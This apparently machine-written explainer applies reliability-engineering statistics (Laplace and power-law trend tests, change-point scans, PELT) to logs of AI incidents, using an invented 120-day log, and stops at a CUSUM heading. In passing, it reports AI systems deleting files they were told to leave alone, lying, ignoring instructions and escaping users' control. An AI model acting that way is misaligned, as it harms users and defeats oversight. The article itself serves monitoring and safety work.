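# Detecting escalation from sudden shifts in the rate of AI failures

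## Incidents as a series of dates, and what case-by-case review cannot see

Companies and agencies that run AI systems keep records of failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or a coding agent deleting files it was told to leave alone. Triage usually follows, in which a reviewer checks that the report is genuine, assigns it a severity level and passes it to whoever handles that level. An analyst can also use the same records to check whether incidents are arriving faster than before. Reliability engineers have studied that question for machines since the 1950s, and statisticians have methods for detecting a change in a stream of observations while it is still under way. Analysts have only recently begun applying these methods to AI systems.

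In July 2026 the Loss of Control Observatory, a project with UK government funding, recorded more than 300 reports of AI systems escaping their users' control, lying or ignoring instructions. That was almost double the June number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

### An example log

An invented log for a single AI system over 120 days lists twelve minor incidents, on days 14, 31, 43, 60, 72, 88, 93, 97, 103, 106, 112 and 116. In earlier years of the same invented record, the normal rate was one incident per 15 days.

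Counting from the start of the log, the gaps are 14, 17, 12, 17, 12, 16, 5, 4, 6, 3, 6 and 4 days. The first six average 14.7 days, almost exactly the normal pace, and the last six average 4.7 days.

A reviewer assessing each incident as it came in would have correctly classified all twelve as minor. The total isn't very striking either, since the normal rate is eight incidents per 120 days on average, and twelve or more would occur by chance about one time in nine. The speed-up shows in the spacing between incidents, which nobody in the triage process is assigned to check.

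Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that current AI incident frameworks, including legal ones, assess incidents individually. The public AI Incident Database gives each incident its own page and number, and the numbers now reach at least 1,697. Research on complaints about algorithms also tends to focus on individual cases. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) observes that most of the machine-learning fairness literature treats a person's report as a way to change that person's outcome, and seldom as evidence about the system as a whole.

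### Incident, interval, rate, exposure

An *incident* is one recorded event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm or a defined failure, but definitions vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the EU AI Act's "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has already happened. It also lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For work on rates, using the same definition throughout matters more than which one is chosen. If a team starts logging near misses in month three, or starts entering each user's complaint separately, its recorded incident rate will rise without any change in the system. Reliability engineers have a similar choice, since *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST,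 leaves it to them and their customers to define what a failure is.

An *interval* is the time, or the amount of use, between one incident and the next. The first interval in the example log starts on day 0.

The *failure rate* is the expected number of incidents per unit of time, meaning the number a system in this condition would produce on average. It can't be observed directly, so we estimate it from the dates of incidents. NIST calls this quantity the rate of occurrence of failures and reserves "failure rate" for parts that fail once and are discarded. The plainer term causes no confusion with AI systems, which people patch and put back into service. The *baseline* is the rate taken as normal, which in the example is one incident per 15 days, or about 0.067 a day.

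*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as the number of sessions, requests or miles driven. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Exposure can also be used in place of calendar time. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, notes that "time" in models of repairable systems can be operating hours, cycles or kilometres run, so long as it never decreases. If the example system handles 1,000 sessions a day, its baseline can also be written as one incident per 15,000 sessions.

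### Why short gaps are common when nothing has changed

Judging whether incidents are happening unusually fast requires a model of what an unchanging system would produce. The standard model is the constant-rate Poisson process, which assumes that incidents occur independently and that the chance of an incident in any short period stays the same over time. NIST describes it as the simplest useful model, and industry uses it widely because most equipment spends most of its life in a long period with a steady failure rate, after early defects and before wear-out. It is less clear whether AI systems have such a period, given how often developers change them, but the model still provides a no-change baseline for comparison with an incident log.

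The distribution of the intervals follows in a few steps. Write λ for the rate. Cut a period of *t* days into *n* very short slices, so that each slice has a chance of about λ*t*/*n* of containing an incident. The chance that all *n* slices are empty is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ, and as the slices get shorter this approaches e^(−λ*t*). Now an interval is longer than *t* exactly when the *t* days after an incident are empty. So

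P(interval > *t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

which is the exponential distribution, with an average of 1/λ.

Short intervals are more likely than long ones, and a few very long ones pull the average up. With a baseline of one incident per 15 days, 63% of intervals are shorter than the 15-day average and half are shorter than 10.4 days. About 28% last five days or less, and 18% last three days or less. In a run of twelve intervals, the chance that at least one lasts three days or less is 91%. The three days between day 103 and day 106 therefore do not by themselves show that the rate has risen. The process is also memoryless, so an incident is no more likely on the day after ten quiet days than it was on the first.

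A single gap of six days or less has a probability of 33%, but six in a row have a probability of about one in 800. That figure overstates the evidence, because both the six gaps and the six-day limit were chosen after looking at the log, and a proper test has to allow for that.

The example's first six intervals are also unrealistically regular, all falling between 12 and 17 days. In a Poisson process, an interval falls in that range only 13% of the time, and six in a row would do so about four times in a million. Intervals in a real log would vary more from the start, so a speed-up would be harder to see by eye.

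### The shuffling argument

The case against relying on triage alone does not depend on reviewers being careless. It goes like this:

1. A rule that looks at one incident gives a verdict that depends only on features of that incident: what the system did, whom it harmed, how badly.
2. The failure rate is not a feature of any one incident. It belongs to the whole set of dates.
3. One can therefore put the intervals in a different order, and so change how the rate behaves over the period, while leaving the nature and severity of every incident as they were.
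4. Every verdict then stays the same, whether the incidents speed up, slow down or do neither. No rule of this kind can tell these cases apart.

The table applies this to the example log. All three rows use the same twelve intervals.

| Order of the intervals | Days of the incidents | Incidents in each 30 days | Average interval | Triage verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 14, 31, 43, 60, 72, 88, 93, 97, 103, 106, 112, 116 | 1, 3, 2, 6 | 9.7 days | 12 minor |
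| Long and short alternating | 14, 19, 36, 40, 52, 58, 75, 78, 90, 96, 112, 116 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 9.7 days | 12 minor |
| Reversed | 4, 10, 13, 19, 23, 28, 44, 56, 73, 85, 102, 116 | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 9.7 days | 12 minor |

The first premise is the most open to attack, because an incident's date is one of its features and shuffling changes it. But a date such as "day 103" has no bearing on severity, and it gives no information about pace until it is compared with the other dates. A rule that makes this comparison is no longer judging a single incident on its own.

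The table's fourth column shows the same average interval in all three rows, so a manager who relies on a summary statistic can miss the change as completely as a reviewer who reads one report at a time. In reliability engineering, Harold Ascher and Harry Feingold, whose 1984 book was probably the first devoted to the reliability of systems that people repair and reuse, contrasted a "happy" system, whose failures become less frequent, with a "sad" one, whose failures become more frequent. According to lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *Repairable Systems/Recurrent Events/Counting Processes* (2013), they complained that engineers did not recognise the difference. Engineers treated the times between failures as independent draws from one fixed distribution, and under that assumption the order carries no information.

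An analysis that makes this mistaken assumption can give the opposite of the correct result, as John Usher demonstrated in 1993. Hogge (2012) cites the demonstration in *Effective Measurement of Reliability of Repairable USAF Systems*, a thesis at the US Air Force's institute of technology. Hogge judged the Air Force's standard measure, operating hours divided by number of failures, too slow to act on even at its best. The running average in the example log is also slow to change. On day 103, the average gap since day 0 is still 11.4 days, although the last three gaps averaged five.

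Drug regulators have a similar problem, even though they have far more reports than the AI field does and far more practice in reading them. They usually screen side-effect reports by checking whether a drug and a symptom appear together more often than expected from the rest of the database. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports*, a study of the European database EudraVigilance, notes that analysts usually calculate these measures from cumulative data, which is likely to make them insensitive to short-term changes. The study concludes that regulators need other tools to notice such changes promptly.

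### Two objections

A reviewer who remembers handling the incidents of days 93, 97 and 103 is unlikely to judge the one on day 106 in isolation. That reviewer is using the other dates, which the triage rule leaves out. Seeing the pattern therefore still requires those dates, and the open question is how well reviewers can track them from memory.

Reviewers who see only their own cases may not notice that failures have become more frequent. Suppose three reviewers take incidents in turn. The first gets incidents from days 14, 60, 93 and 106, the second from days 31, 72, 97 and 112, and the third from days 43, 88, 103 and 116. The latest gaps in their caseloads are 13, 15 and 13 days. A reviewer who remembers the system's baseline as roughly one incident a fortnight will find nothing odd in that, although the system is now failing three times as often.

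Comparing each incident only with the previous one doesn't help much either. A rule that flags any incident within six days of the last one raises six flags on the example log, six on the alternating version and five on the reversed one, in which incidents are becoming less frequent. A rule that distinguishes these logs has to combine several past intervals.

People make the opposite error too, seeing patterns in chance. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* reports a small poll that asked scientists whether three sequences of eight births seemed equally likely: four boys then four girls, eight girls, and a mixed order. Of 44 respondents, 24 said no, though any specific sequence is as likely as any other. The poll is weak evidence about incident reviewers, and some respondents may have been comparing "all girls" with "some mixture", which do differ in probability. Still, the result is relevant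 because exponential intervals between incidents produce clumps by chance, and people read meaning into them. A reviewer's hunch that "we have had a lot of these lately" has no known false alarm rate.

The other objection is that some incidents warrant a response whatever their rate. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, responders should not wait for a second case to establish a trend. This seems correct. Gomez and colleagues' escalation framework lists a few such events, including weapons assistance and theft of a model's weights, to be escalated at once whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must always report smallpox. The shuffling argument supports adding a rule about rates to this kind of rule about severity.

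The trial protocol *Subcutaneous tunnelling versus conventional insertion of peripherally inserted central catheters* combines case-by-case review with a count. It calls for the safety board to meet after one severe adverse event, but refers minor events to the board only once a single site has had more than three. The count has no stated time window, so it does not measure a rate. Applied to the example log, the rule for minor events would trigger on day 60, at the fourth incident, although the system was behaving exactly as it had for years.

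### Three questions about the same dates

"Are incidents escalating?" runs together questions that need different methods and partly different data.

One question is whether there is a trend, meaning that the incidents speed up over a fixed period by more than chance would produce. Lindqvist describes the usual procedure for repairable systems, which starts with a test for trend. The analyst may treat the intervals between failures as interchangeable if the test finds no trend, but otherwise needs a model in which the rate varies with time.

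Another question is when the rate changed. In the example log, day 88 looks like the obvious answer once all 120 days are visible. On day 97, though, a team would have seen only two short gaps, of five and four days. An unchanged system produces two successive gaps of five days or less about 8% of the time. A team watching live has to decide how many short gaps to wait for before it acts, and waiting for more reduces false alarms but delays the response.

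The last question is whether the system itself changed. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts combine how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. A change in any of these could explain the near-doubling in the Observatory's count between June and July. The same is true of the increase in the example log. If the number of daily sessions had tripled after day 88, the rate per session would hardly have changed. The dates alone can't distinguish these explanations, so an analyst also needs separate records of how much people used the system and how incidents were recorded.

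## Testing whether failures are speeding up: methods from reliability engineering

The usual tests for a speed-up come from engineers who work on machines that are repaired after each failure and can fail again. Ascher and Feingold's *Repairable systems reliability* (1984), the source of the terms "happy" and "sad" systems, lists "misconceptions and their causes" in its subtitle. The main misconception was to treat such a machine like a part that fails once and is thrown away.

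### Parts that fail once and systems that fail again

A light bulb fails only once. Its *hazard* at a given age is the rate at which bulbs that have lasted to that age fail. An engineer can estimate the hazard from a large batch by dividing the number of bulbs that fail each month by the number still working at the start of that month. A building where a caretaker replaces dead bulbs can have many failures, so engineers instead use its failure rate, which is the number of failures per unit of time across the whole building.

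The two quantities need not move together. Suppose every bulb becomes more likely to fail as it ages, and the caretaker replaces each failed bulb with a new one. After some years the building holds bulbs of all ages, and its failure rate settles at a steady level even though every bulb is wearing out. *Hazard Functions, Renewal Rates and Peril Rates* (Ascher, 1970) shows that in a system of two parts, the time to the first failure and the time from the first to the second are independent and follow the same distribution only if both parts have constant hazards.

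Lindqvist describes two extremes of repair. A *perfect repair* leaves the system as good as new, so the times between failures are independent draws from one distribution. Statisticians call this a renewal process, and it has no trend. A *minimal repair* leaves the system exactly as it was just before it failed, so failures follow a Poisson process whose rate can change over time but isn't affected by the failures themselves.

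Patching a deployed AI model is closer to minimal repair. If a chatbot gives a dangerous dose for one drug and the developer adds a filter for that drug, nearly everything that produced the answer is still in place. Many incidents lead to no fix.

AI models differ from machines in a few ways. Model weights don't wear out, so an unchanged model with unchanged users should fail as often in its third year as in its first. A rise in failures must have another cause, such as a new version, a new tool the model can call, or users who have learned how to provoke a failure. A new version is a different system, so incidents from before its release may be poor evidence of how often it will fail. A patch usually reaches every copy of a model at once, so a bad one can raise the failure rate everywhere overnight, whereas a mechanic's mistake affects one machine. These differences make sudden jumps in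 the failure rate more likely in AI systems than the gradual rise from wear that the classical tests look for.

The *bathtub curve*, the best-known picture of failure over a lifetime, is less useful than it looks. It shows a high failure rate early on, a long steady period that the constant-rate model describes, and a rise as wear sets in. NIST says the curve fits repaired systems as well as single parts, citing "much empirical evidence". But Krohn (1969), in *Hazard Versus Renewal Rate of Electronic Items*, pointed out that engineers were using one curve for two different quantities, the hazard of parts and the failure rate of repaired equipment. A year later, Ascher was still asking the field to publish the data needed to put the reliability of repaired systems on a firm basis. For AI, the early peak is plausible because new users quickly find a release's flaws, but nothing obvious corresponds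 to wear-out.

### The Laplace test

The simplest trend test asks whether the incidents fall late in the period on average. Suppose the rate is constant and *n* incidents occurred in a period of *τ* days. No day is then more likely than any other to contain an incident, and the incidents are independent, so the *n* dates behave like *n* random draws spread evenly over the period. One such draw has an average of *τ*/2 and a variance of *τ*²/12. The mean of *n* draws has the same average and a standard deviation of *τ*/√(12*n*). The test statistic is the distance of the mean date from the midpoint, in units of that standard deviation:

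U = (mean date − *τ*/2) / (*τ*/√(12*n*))

A positive U means that incidents are bunched towards the end. If the rate is constant, U closely follows the standard normal distribution. *TTT-based tests for trend in repairable systems data* (Kvaløy and Lindqvist, 1998) states that three failures are enough for this approximation to work.

The twelve dates in the example log add up to 935, so their mean is 77.9. The midpoint is day 60 and the standard deviation is 120/√144 = 10 days:

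U = (77.9 − 60) / 10 = 1.79

An unchanged system would score this high or higher about 4% of the time (the *p-value*). This one-sided figure is appropriate if the analyst decided beforehand to look only for a speed-up. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large slowdowns, gives about 7%.

The result is suggestive, but twelve incidents are too few to expect much more. If the rate did triple on day 88, from one incident per 15 days to one per five, U would exceed the usual 5% cutoff of 1.645 a little under half the time, so a low score is weak evidence that nothing has changed. According to NIST, precision depends on the number of failures, and hardly at all on how many units were running or for how long.

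The test also compares failure dates only with each other, not with a baseline rate, so a system that failed at three times its normal rate from day 0 to day 120 would score around zero.

The test works with any measure of time, including the amount of use. If daily sessions had tripled after day 88, the 120 days would have included 184,000 sessions instead of 120,000. Timing the same twelve incidents by session count would then give a U of 0.16, and the trend would disappear.

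The formula applies only when the end of the period was fixed in advance, which teams can easily overlook. If someone runs the test because an incident has just happened, the incident sets the end date. Kvaløy and Lindqvist's version for that case leaves the last incident out of the count and the average. The difference matters on day 116 of the example log, where the correct score is 1.63 but the fixed-end formula gives 2.06.

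### The power-law model and the MIL-HDBK-189 test

U says whether incidents are speeding up but not how fast they are now arriving. For that an analyst needs a model of the rate. The most widely used one began with an observation by James Duane, who was plotting test data from generators, hydro-mechanical devices and jet engines in the early 1960s. When he divided the number of failures so far by the test time so far, and put both the result and the time on logarithmic scales, the points tended to fall on a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means a power law:

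expected incidents by time *t* = λ*t*^β

Larry Crow later turned this into a Poisson process with a changing rate. Engineers call it the Crow-AMSAA model, after Crow and the US Army analysis office that adopted it. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (MIL-HDBK-189C, 2011) uses it to track whether weapons under development are getting more reliable.

The exponent β describes the direction of change. At β = 1 the expected number of incidents grows in step with time, so the rate is constant. Below 1 the system is improving. Above 1 the count grows faster than time, and the rate, which is λβ*t*^(β−1), keeps rising. The standard estimate for a fixed period is

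β = *n* / Σ ln(*τ*/T)

where the sum runs over the incident dates T. In the example log the twelve logarithms add up to 6.89, so β is 12/6.89, or about 1.74. With that exponent, doubling the time since the start multiplies the expected total by 3.3 and the rate by 1.7.

The estimated rate at the end of the period is β times the average rate. The log averages one incident per 10 days (12 in 120 days), so the current interval is 10/1.74, or about 5.7 days. With so few incidents, the estimate of β tends to be too high. The Department of Defense corrects for this when it checks the model's fit, by multiplying β by (*n* − 1)/*n*. Here that would lower β to 1.60 and make the current interval 6.3 days. The margins are wide even with larger samples. In the Department of Defense's worked example, 45 failures over 300 hours give a current interval of 8.1 hours, with a 90% range from 5.7 to 11.9.

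The matching test, usually named after the handbook, uses the same sum:

M = 2 Σ ln(*τ*/T)

If the rate is constant, each date divided by *τ* is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Twice the negative logarithm of such a number follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so M, the sum of *n* such terms, follows one with 2*n*. The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so M should be about 24 here, and late incidents make it smaller. For this log, M is 13.8, with a p-value just under 0.05. The same calculation also gives a 90% range for β of roughly 1.0 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no trend to a very steep one.

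The three orderings of the same twelve intervals, which case-by-case triage couldn't tell apart, now come out differently.

| Order of the intervals | Laplace U (one-sided p) | M (one-sided p) | Exponent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 1.79 (0.04) | 13.8 (0.049) | 1.74 |
| Long and short alternating | 0.55 (0.29) | 18.7 (0.23) | 1.28 |
| Reversed | −1.23 (0.89) | 31.7 (0.87) | 0.76 |

The alternating log has an exponent of 1.28 even though its incidents are not speeding up. With twelve incidents, an exponent that far above 1 is not unusual.

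The right test depends on how one expects the failure rate to rise. Kvaløy and Lindqvist note in their 1998 review that the Laplace test is the best available when the rate grows exponentially, and the handbook test is best when it follows a power law. For incident logs, I would give more weight to another difference between the tests.

The logarithm makes M sensitive to the earliest dates. If the first incident had come on day 4 instead of day 14, the p-value of M would rise from 0.049 to 0.12, while U would fall only from 1.79 to 1.71. The power law also treats day 0 as the start of the system's life, but the example log starts partway through a longer record, so a fitted rate of zero on day 0 contradicts the years of incidents before it.

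### When the intervals are not exponential

Both tests compare the log with a constant-rate Poisson process, so a low p-value could mean either that there is a trend or that the process was never Poisson. In 1974 Peter Lewis and David Robinson noticed that the Laplace test often indicated trends where none could exist, mostly when the intervals between failures were more variable than they would be under an exponential distribution. Long quiet spells broken by bursts of failures can move the mean failure date away from the midpoint by chance.

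Their correction divides U by the *coefficient of variation* of the intervals, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. This is 1 for exponential intervals, leaving the score unchanged, and larger for bursty ones, so the score shrinks. If the example log had the same U but a coefficient of 1.5, the corrected score would be 1.19 and the p-value about 0.12. Incident logs may well be bursty, since one bad release or one widely shared trick can produce several reports in a week.

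The correction can also strengthen a result. *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data* (Kvaløy and Lindqvist, 2018) adapts it to observation periods that end at a fixed time and applies it to recordings of bowel activity in 19 people. The cycles were fairly regular, with a coefficient of variation of 0.53. The correction raised the Laplace score from 1.95 to 3.67 and lowered the two-sided p-value from 0.051 to 0.00024.

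The same happens with the example log, whose intervals have a coefficient of variation of 0.57. The correction raises its score from 1.79 to about 3.1 and lowers the p-value to roughly one in a thousand. This result deserves some suspicion, because the first six intervals are unrealistically regular and that regularity increases the corrected score. The score also depends on how the variation is estimated. Another estimator that Kvaløy and Lindqvist discuss, based on differences between neighbouring intervals, would raise it above 5. In their simulations, the corrected tests gave somewhat too many false alarms in small samples with regular intervals.

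For small samples, they suggest shuffling the completed intervals many times and counting how often the shuffled order shows a trend as strong as the real one. In the example log, this happens in about one shuffle in a thousand, which is consistent with the corrected score of 3.1. Shuffling doesn't assume a particular distribution, so it is safer for a log of a dozen incidents. But it assumes that intervals are interchangeable when there is no trend, and bursts of related incidents violate that assumption.

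These tests are all poor at detecting a failure rate that falls and then rises. Kvaløy and Lindqvist's other example is a loading machine in a Swedish mine that failed 36 times in 2,000 hours, often at first, less often in the middle and often again at the end. The corrected Laplace test gave a p-value of 0.50 because the early and late failures balanced out, while a version designed for such patterns found a significant trend. An AI system could show the same pattern if its developer fixes early flaws and then ships a worse version. The Anderson-Darling test, which measures any departure from evenly spread dates, can detect this pattern but is less likely than the others to detect a simple speed-up. On the example log it gives 1.78, below the 2.49 needed for significance at the 5% level.

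### Software models that expect improvement

Most software engineering models of failure over time, which would seem the natural choice for AI, assume that debugging makes failures less frequent. In the model that Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda published in 1972, a program begins with N faults, each of which adds the same amount φ to the failure rate. Every failure exposes one fault, which the programmer removes completely without adding new ones. After *k* fixes, the rate is φ(N − *k*). If a program with ten faults fails every 15 days on average at first, it will fail every 30 days on average after five fixes.

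Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto's model of 1979 treats the number of faults as random and lets the expected count of failures level off:

expected failures by time *t* = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

Here *a* is the number of failures that would ever occur and *b* is the speed at which testing finds them. The rate, *ab*e^(−*bt*), can only fall. Fitting this model to the example log fails because a positive *b* requires a mean incident date before the midpoint of the period, and the log's mean date is almost 18 days after it.

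These assumptions were reasonable for a fixed program in testing. Kvaløy and Lindqvist's 1998 paper gives software as the typical example of a system whose failures become less frequent. But a deployed AI model has no set of faults that can be counted. A developer who trains a model to stop giving one kind of bad answer may make another kind more common, and new users keep making requests that nobody tested. Later software reliability models allow for imperfect fixes, but an analyst looking for escalation should start with a model in which the failure rate can rise or fall.

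The military handbook isn't a ready-made substitute either. According to the foreword to its 2009 edition, as reproduced by EverySpec, an online library of military standards, the handbook doesn't cover the testing and planning of software reliability growth. It covers software failures only when they occur in tests of a larger system.

### Extrapolating to a failure date

If intervals keep shrinking, it is tempting to ask when they will reach zero. Researchers who forecast landslides and volcanic eruptions do almost exactly this. In 1985 Teruki Fukuzono reported experiments in which artificial rain fell on model slopes until they collapsed. Before a collapse, the soil's acceleration grew as a power of its speed. Barry Voight proposed in 1988 that the same relation holds for volcanoes, with measurements such as ground movement or earthquake activity in place of the speed of soil. For a rate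 *r* it reads

d*r*/d*t* = *A**r*^α

α is often about 2, in which case the inverse of the rate, 1/*r*, falls in a straight line over time. The forecaster plots 1/*r* against time and extends the line to zero to find the expected date of collapse. For a series of events, 1/*r* is the interval between events.

The intervals in the example log got shorter once, after day 88, and then stayed about the same. A straight line through all twelve intervals, each plotted at the day it ended, slopes down because of that single drop and reaches zero around day 155, five weeks after the log ends. A manager might wrongly take this to mean that something terrible will happen then. A line through only the last six intervals is almost flat and reaches zero around day 1,900.

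The extrapolation has a physical basis for slopes and volcanoes. Cracks weaken the material, which puts more stress on what is left and makes the cracks grow faster until the material gives way. The projected date also corresponds to a definite event, the landslide or eruption. Nobody has shown that AI incidents cause further incidents in this way, and it is unclear what event an interval of zero would represent. Some feedback is conceivable, for example when users share a way around a model's safeguards and each success attracts more people to try it. But that kind of spread slows as it runs out of new users, and the number of incidents can't exceed the number of uses. Until someone demonstrates a mechanism and tests forecasts against real outcomes, a projected failure date for an AI system has no sound basis.

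### Sudden jumps and daily testing

The power-law model fits the example log with a rate that rises smoothly from day 0, and its summary numbers don't show the problem with this. The model expects 1.1, 2.5, 3.7 and 4.7 incidents in the four 30-day blocks, but the actual counts are 1, 3, 2 and 6. It puts the interval between incidents at about 7 days on day 88, although the six intervals up to then averaged 14.7 days and the six after it averaged 4.7. An engineer using the model to find the cause would look for a gradual deterioration, when it would be more useful to look for what changed around day 88.

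The Department of Defense lists large jumps among the conditions under which the model will not fit, and provides a goodness-of-fit test to detect them. The test statistic for the example log is 0.07, below the roughly 0.2 needed to reject the model. Twelve incidents are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual change, so an analyst who suspects a particular release has to check directly whether the failure rate changed at its date.

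All the p-values above also assume a single test on a date chosen in advance. A team watching a live system would more likely run the Laplace test every evening. Once the log has three incidents, U first exceeds 1.645 on day 106. It falls back below by day 109, because three days without incidents have moved the midpoint later, and exceeds 1.645 again on day 112. If the team stops at the first crossing, the 5% false alarm rate no longer applies, because a system with an unchanged failure rate would have had another chance to cross the threshold every evening. Methods built for continuous monitoring use thresholds that account for these repeated chances. One is CUSUM, a running score that rises when incidents come faster than the baseline.

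## Finding the date a rate changed and raising an alarm as incidents arrive

A *change point* is a date on which the failure rate moves from one level to another. An analyst can look for one in a closed log, using the incidents before and after it, or watch for one while incidents are still arriving. Both tasks use the same comparison of likelihoods, which is easier to follow with a closed log.

### Testing every possible date

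Suppose the developer of the system in the example log released a new version just before the incident on day 88, and an analyst wants to know whether the failure rate changed with it. Under a constant rate λ, the likelihood of *n* incidents on particular dates in *t* days is λⁿe^(−λ*t*), which is highest when λ = *n*/*t*. The analyst works this out for a single rate (12 incidents in 120 days) and for two rates (5 in the first 88 days and 7 in the last 32), then takes twice the logarithm of the ratio:

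score = 2 × [5 ln(5/88) + 7 ln(7/32) − 12 ln(12/120)] = 5.3

Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so the score can't be negative. If the rate had not changed, a date chosen in advance would score above 3.84 about 5% of the time. A score of 5.3 would therefore be fairly good evidence that something changed with the release.

Often nobody has a date in mind, so the analyst computes the score for every possible date and chooses the date with the highest score. This method is called a likelihood-ratio scan. In the example log, splits just before days 60, 72, 88, 93 and 97 score 3.1, 3.5, 5.3, 4.3 and 3.2, and 5.3 is the highest score for any split. The score changes abruptly at each incident. For example, moving the split from just before the incident on day 88 to just after it lowers the score from 5.3 to 2.9, because the incident then counts towards the slow period.

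The figure of 3.84 no longer applies, because the analyst has in effect run many tests and kept the best result. If the rate is constant, there is a 2% chance that seven or more of the twelve incidents fall in the last 32 days, but about a 17% chance that some split of the log gives evidence of a rise at least as strong. So day 88 is the best candidate for the date of a change, but the scan doesn't show that the rate changed at all. The Laplace test, which doesn't search for a date, gave a p-value of 0.04 on the same log.

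Critical values for a scan come from simulation. In *Change point analysis of an exponential model based on Phi-divergence test-statistics*, Batsidis, Martín and colleagues (2011) simulated 5,000 sequences with a constant rate at each of several lengths. They scanned the intervals between incidents, which gives slightly different scores from scanning the dates. For 40 intervals, the shortest length they tried, their 5% critical value corresponds to a score of about 9.2. The example log has only twelve intervals, and its highest score on this version of the scan is 3.7.

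There is also a formula for the critical value in very long sequences, but it is inaccurate at the lengths that incident logs have. For 40 intervals it would give a critical value of about 13. *On the Likelihood Ratio Test for a Change Point*, which derived the formula, reports that with fewer than 400 observations, a test meant to give 5% false alarms gives less than 1%, so an analyst who used it would miss real changes.

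Even with the right critical value, the scan needs a fair amount of data. In Batsidis and colleagues' simulations with 40 intervals, when the rate changed halfway through, the scan detected a tripling 77% of the time but a doubling only 33%. With 100 intervals, these figures rose to 99% and 78%.

The scan was also better at finding early changes than late ones. It found a tripling of the rate 59% of the time when the change came after the eighth of 40 intervals, but only 43% of the time when it came after the 32nd. *The Likelihood Ratio Test for the Change Point Problem* (Haccou, Meelis and van de Geer, 1988) reported the same asymmetry. This is a drawback for incident work, where the change that matters most is usually a recent increase in the rate.

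Scores are also unreliable near the ends of a log. If one of twelve incidents happened in the last hour of the 120 days, a split just before it would score about 9, because one incident in an hour implies a very high rate. The vast majority of tests in econometrics avoid this problem by leaving out dates near either end, according to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a review of these methods. Ignoring the first and last 15% of the example log would rule out any change after day 102. That is acceptable in a historical study, but a team that wants to detect a change from last week needs another method.

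### The coal-mining disasters

The standard data for testing these methods are the dates of British coal-mining disasters that killed at least ten people. B. A. Maguire and two colleagues published the original series in 1952, and R. G. Jarrett corrected and extended it in 1979. Siegmund (1987), in *Confidence Sets in Change-Point Problems*, scanned Jarrett's 190 intervals between disasters, which run from March 1851 to March 1962, and found the best split after interval 124, in 1890. Disasters were less frequent after the split.

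Siegmund also worked out how precisely the date can be estimated, by keeping every date whose likelihood is close enough to the highest. For the coal data, the 90% confidence set contains intervals 115 to 130, plus 132 and 133. If the change came after interval 124, the earlier rate was between 2.3 and 5.3 times the later one. Even with 190 intervals and a large fall in the rate, the date is uncertain by several years. The example log is much less informative. In Siegmund's simplest case, normally distributed data with known averages, a 95% confidence set includes dates with scores up to about 6.5 below the peak. The peak in the example log is only 5.3, so by that standard we could not exclude any date.

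Parliament passed the Coal Mines Regulation Act in 1887, and many analysts mark it on their charts. Its closeness to the estimated date of the rate change suggests that the law may have played a part, but a scan cannot separate the effect of a law from that of new equipment or a different number of miners.

It is also unclear whether the rate fell in one step. *Locally adaptive smoothing with Markov random fields and shrinkage priors* (2015) notes that one can't tell by eye whether the change was abrupt or gradual, and that statisticians have fitted both kinds of model. A scan for a single change will return a best date even if the change was gradual. *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) divides the yearly counts into three periods, with changes around 1886 and 1947 and averages of 3.25, 1.15 and 0.27 disasters a year.

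### Several changes and the PELT penalty

A simple way to look for several changes is to scan for one, cut the log there, and scan each part again until no date scores above the critical value. This can fail if the rate rises and later returns to normal, because no single cut separates the high-rate period from the rest.

The alternative is to compare all possible ways of dividing the log. A log of only twelve intervals has 2,048 possible divisions, and each additional interval doubles that number. PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm Killick and colleagues introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), finds the best division without trying them all.

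PELT gives each segment a cost that is low when a single rate fits it well. Here the cost is minus twice the log-likelihood, so that it matches the scores above. More segments always fit better, so PELT also charges a fixed penalty β for each change point. It works through the log from the start. Write F(*t*) for the lowest total cost of the first *t* intervals. Then

F(*t*) = the lowest value, over all *s* < *t*, of F(*s*) + cost of intervals *s*+1 to *t* + β

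where *s* is the position of the last change before *t*. The saving comes from pruning. If a position *s* already does so badly at *t* that F(*s*) plus the cost of the intervals since then exceeds F(*t*), it can never again be the best place for the last change, and the algorithm drops it. *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014) explains when this makes PELT fast. Computing time grows in proportion to the length of the data if change points keep appearing at a steady rate. If they are rare, few positions drop out, and in the worst case time grows with the square of the length. For an incident log with a few thousand entries, either is manageable.

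The choice of β matters more than PELT's speed. Adding one change lowers the cost of the example log by 3.7, so PELT reports a change after day 88 if β is below 3.7 and no change if it is above. A common rule sets β to ln *n* times the number of extra parameters. Counting only the new rate as an extra parameter and counting the date as well are both defensible, but with twelve intervals the first gives a β of 2.5, so PELT reports the change, and the second gives 5.0, so it does not.

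PELT finds the best division of a log for a chosen penalty, but it doesn't show how often it would find a change point in a log with a constant rate. With 40 intervals, a penalty of ln *n* is 3.7, far below the 9.2 that a scan needs for a 5% false alarm rate, so an analyst who uses it should expect many spurious changes. A safer approach is to simulate logs with a constant rate and raise the penalty until PELT seldom divides them.

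### CUSUM: a score for each new interval

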